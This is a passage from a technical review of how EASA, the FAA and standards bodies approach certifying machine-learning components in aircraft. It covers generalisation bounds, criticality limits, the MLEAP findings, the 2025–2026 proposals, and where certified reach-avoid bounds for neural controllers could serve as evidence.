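- SA-01 requires a safety assessment that deals with whatever is specific to machine learning.
- SA-02 requires applicants to identify the data that must be recorded in service.
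- SA-03 requires metrics, target values and thresholds for checking in service that the design assumptions still hold.

Under SA-01, the applicant lists the ways an AI/ML constituent can fail, chooses performance metrics and works out how they translate into a probability for each failure mode. EASA uses "AI/ML constituent" to mean a learned model together with the conventional steps before and after it. When a quantitative assessment is required, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of each probability. This clearly differs from how EASA treats conventional software.

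Test results alone would be too optimistic, so EASA also asks for a margin based on the generalisation gap. This is the difference between a model's average error on the data used to develop it, $E_{\text{in}}$, and its average error on new inputs of the same kind, $E_{\text{out}}$. A generalisation bound limits the gap with a stated confidence:

$$P\big(E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + \text{gap}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

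EASA accepts two approaches to such bounds, one based on how complex the model is and one based on evaluating the finished model. For the second approach, suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and makes a dangerous error in 100 of 100,000 independent test images. These images played no part in its training. The measured error is 0.001. At 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of

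$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{2 \times 100{,}000}} \approx 0.0059,$$

which gives a bound of 0.0069. An exact binomial calculation from the same data gives 0.0013. The margin therefore depends strongly on the mathematics chosen, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

The applicant next works out how later processing changes the figure. If the network processes ten images per second and the system takes the majority result from each group of three, the exact bound implies at most about 0.07 wrong results per hour, provided the errors are independent. That is one in about 15 hours, while the objective for a major failure condition allows one in 100,000 hours. Errors on successive images are rarely independent, as the runway-sign example showed. EASA also warns applicants to check for correlated errors before claiming a benefit from duplicated functions.

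If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training more to get a tighter bound, or changing the system's architecture. EASA also notes that the bounds hold on average over inputs and only for almost all data sets, so applicants should identify the regions of the operating domain where errors are high and find ways to mitigate them.

EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is inherent randomness such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Under its scheme, the quantitative assessment should account for aleatory uncertainty in a way that doesn't compromise safety, while learning assurance covers epistemic uncertainty. In a certificate, the modelled noise is aleatory and doubt about the plant model is epistemic. That doubt can easily contribute more to the risk than the noise does, as the calculations with a 1% model doubt showed, yet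 EASA's scheme doesn't require a probability for it. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

The worked approach for SA-01 relies on measured errors and generalisation bounds and does not mention proofs about a closed loop. Formal methods fit more naturally into learning assurance, where an applicant has to show that a model is stable and robust. EASA and Collins Aerospace explored this use in a joint 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing. A proof that small input changes cause only small output changes is useful evidence about a network, but it doesn't establish what an aircraft will do over the next 100 steps.

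### The limit on criticality

EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at level A or B. It cites limited operating experience with the guidance and a lack of methods for meeting some of the more difficult objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

A controller's assurance level follows from the severity of the failure it could cause. If an error in the controller could directly cause a catastrophic failure condition, even a correct proof that its failure probability is at most $10^{-12}$ per episode would not lower it to level C.

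The rule is harder to interpret when a conventional monitor and backup protect the aircraft. As Fenn and colleagues noted, level A safety components can allow a learned function to have level C, which is within EASA's limit. But EASA also says that applicants should not reduce assurance levels for items within AI/ML constituents. This could prohibit only further reductions inside a constituent already assigned level C, or it could prohibit using the monitor and backup to justify level C at all. The first reading fits the text better, since EASA tells applicants to allocate levels "down to the AI/ML constituent level". A project would still need EASA's agreement before relying on that reading.

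### What MLEAP found about generalisation bounds

EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find practical ways of meeting the agency's more difficult objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Their final report (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, *MLEAP*, May 2024) gives the contractors' views and does not commit EASA.

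They surveyed the known generalisation bounds and listed misunderstanding them as a pitfall for developers. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so among the networks compared, those that score better on such a measure tend to do worse on new data. A margin calculated from that measure could therefore lead developers to choose the less reliable network.

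A rough calculation shows why bounds based on complexity are difficult to use. A small network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{320{,}000}$ possible versions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 222,000. By the earlier rule for choosing one of $K$ candidates, a bound of 0.01 with 99.9% confidence would require about 22 million independent training images without an error. If the developers fix the network before testing it on fresh images, 688 without an error are enough. More refined complexity bounds can improve on this simple count, but testing on fresh data is usually more practical for a finished network.

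Both approaches assume that the data represent operation, which the contractors had trouble measuring. They reviewed over 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools or methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, so experts still have to interpret the results. Galibert and colleagues nevertheless found the overall results encouraging and the methods useful for structuring an assessment. The confidence level of a failure probability may therefore be exact even though experts still have to judge how well the test data match operation.

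The project's test cases also had modest targets. One was to transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions with a word error rate of 10%, and another was to detect damage to aircraft with 95% accuracy. This may be good enough to help an inspector who checks the result, but these figures are very different from probabilities per flight hour.

The third case was ACAS Xu. Its tables define the right answer at a finite number of points, so a program can in principle compare the network with every entry, making a statistical bound unnecessary for those points. Inputs between the entries need separate evidence.

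### The 2025 proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on machine learning, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice is a consultation draft and has no legal force. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, but it largely leaves the requirements for aviation products to aviation law, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation for this purpose.

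According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site on drone regulation, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist humans (Level 1) or team up with them (Level 2). Reinforcement learning, which is used to train many neural controllers, is to follow later, along with knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. A mathematical certificate is equally valid however the network was trained, but much of the evidence for learning assurance concerns the training data sets, and a controller trained in a simulator has no fixed data set of that kind.

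*Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, reports EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and excludes continuous learning in safety-related systems. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process, while the operator monitors the system in service. Excluding continuous learning suits certified controllers, because a proof covers one fixed set of weights and an update in flight would invalidate it.

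EASA says that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them, but it mentions no failure probability that every learned component would have to meet. The existing objectives for failure conditions would still apply to the aircraft as a whole. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, bases the work on Concept Paper Issue 2, so that paper's limit at level C is the best available guide to the criticality EASA has in mind.

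The consultation period was originally three months. It closed in March, and by 10 September 2026 the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* for the news site AVweb. EASA had also not yet published the second proposal, planned for 2026. That proposal matters more for aircraft designers because it is meant to connect the general framework to the binding regulations for each part of aviation. The terms of reference list Regulation 748/2012, which governs the initial approval of aircraft designs, among the regulations EASA intends to amend.

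### Reinforcement learning and more autonomy

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, in which the human may be remote or absent. It is EASA's most relevant document for a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. It is also the least settled, because it is a draft of guidance that would be advisory even when final.

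EASA assigns a neural controller's level based on its task and what the pilot can do about its decisions. It classifies the high-level task and warns against dividing it into small functions, so a controller can count as Level 2 without the pilot approving ten commands per second. One of EASA's Level 2A examples is an automatic landing system that decides to continue, but that the pilot can overrule by going around. If a human could intervene only after an alert, the system would be Level 3A.

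Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. A certified bound limits how often the modelled system fails but doesn't explain any particular action, so an applicant would still have to meet EASA's separate explainability objectives.

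### The FAA, SAE and EUROCAE

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for future work and sets no requirements for applicants. The FAA distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which continue to change in service. It plans to start with lower-risk uses and proceed step by step. For a new feature in a particular aircraft, the FAA can agree on a method with the applicant in an issue paper, much as EASA does in a Certification Review Item.

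Both regulators look to a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, for a common process. The committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) is writing one standard under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Its drafts focus on models whose training ends before approval, and describe how to derive requirements for a learned component, manage its data, train it, implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify the result.

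EASA described the standard as work in progress in March 2024. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which invites comments on the 2025 proposal, still lists the committee among EASA's partners. The standard wouldn't become binding on publication, because regulators would first have to recognise it as an acceptable way to comply with their rules, as they have done with DO-178C.

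A shared process standard would fill a gap in regulatory guidance. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, observes that EASA has set objectives but no regulatory guidelines cover which tools and methods to use to meet them. An applicant with a supermartingale certificate therefore can't cite a guideline on how much weight the certificate should carry.

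Britain's military regulator comes close to asking for a number with a confidence level. In a notice on AI in aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) expects clear performance targets for the operating context, demonstrated with confidence that matches the risk of failure. It also expects safety cases to reflect the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify risk. The notice doesn't prescribe a method of calculation.

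| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1309, US and European versions | US version last amended in 2024 | Binding in the US; in Europe, part of the specifications used to certify a design |
| FAA and EASA guidance on section 25.1309 | FAA edition from 2024 | Advisory, one accepted way to comply |
| DO-178C / ED-12C, with DO-333 | 2011 | Industry standard that regulators recognise |
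| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding, mostly indirect for aviation products |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Advisory |
| MLEAP final report | May 2024 | Research, contractors' views |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Advisory, a plan |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 3 | June 2026 | Proposed guidance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In development in March 2024 | Draft industry standard, voluntary |

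### Where a reach-avoid bound could enter a certification file

Today, an applicant could use a certified reach-avoid bound as supporting evidence for a learned component at level C or D, under a project-specific agreement. The bound could not demonstrate compliance by itself, and it could not make approval possible for a component at level A or B.

A certified bound would be most directly useful in the quantitative safety assessment, where it could serve as the conservative estimate of a failure mode's probability that EASA asks for under SA-01. At level C, the objective for a major failure condition is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, which is much less demanding than $10^{-9}$. The lowest bound that Badings and colleagues certified, $10^{-6}$ per episode, is 20 times lower than this objective if each two-hour flight contains one episode, but 36 times too high if 10-second episodes run continuously.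 The running example's bound of 0.01, with one episode per two-hour flight, would be five times too high even for a minor condition, for which the objective is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

The plant model is the bigger problem. With one task per two-hour flight, the certified bound and the probability that the model is wrong can total at most $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per episode. If the assessor has to assume that the system always fails when the model is wrong, a 1% doubt about the model is 500 times too high. Expert judgement can't support a doubt as low as one in 50,000, so the applicant would need to test the real system, and those tests might then provide most of the evidence for the failure probability.

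Automatic landing is a useful precedent for the form of the argument, because applicants already combine simulations with flight tests. A proof could strengthen such a case by covering every permitted starting state, including combinations that random simulation might miss. However, landing models are much larger than the systems for which neural controllers have certificates so far, and automatic landing is critical enough that a learned controller would usually fall outside EASA's limit.

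A bound could also help engineers design a protected system, by giving an upper limit on how often the backup has to take over. If the backup is conventional software, its developers can follow the established standards, including DO-333 for proofs about its code.

In each case, the bound would need other evidence beside it:

- **The hazard.** The file has to show which failure condition the unsafe set represents, and what happens in runs that never reach the target.
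- **The operating domain.** Engineers have to describe the conditions in which the controller will work and show that episodes begin inside the certified starting set. EASA also expects monitoring to detect inputs outside the domain, with functions that keep the aircraft safe when this happens.
- **The plant model.** Flight tests must support the equations and the noise distribution, especially in rare conditions such as strong gusts.
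- **The exposure.** The conversion to flight hours needs a justified number of episodes per flight and, if episodes follow one another, a proof of where each one ends.
- **The network on the aircraft.** The applicant has to show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one in the proof, despite different rounding or compressed weights.
- **The rest of the system.** Hardware still needs failure rates, and the conventional software around the network still needs its development assurance level.
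- **Operation.** Under SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant has to record data and set thresholds that reveal when an assumption no longer holds. For a certificate, these could include gust strength, sensor errors and the share of episodes that start outside the permitted set.

The software that produced the proof also needs scrutiny. Under the usual aviation principle, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and EASA repeats this principle for AI-based tools in its 2026 conference paper. The program that trains a certificate therefore needs no qualification, because the verifier checks the result. The verifier itself needs either qualification or a second checker written by another team. A second checker is realistic because checking a finished certificate is simpler than finding one.
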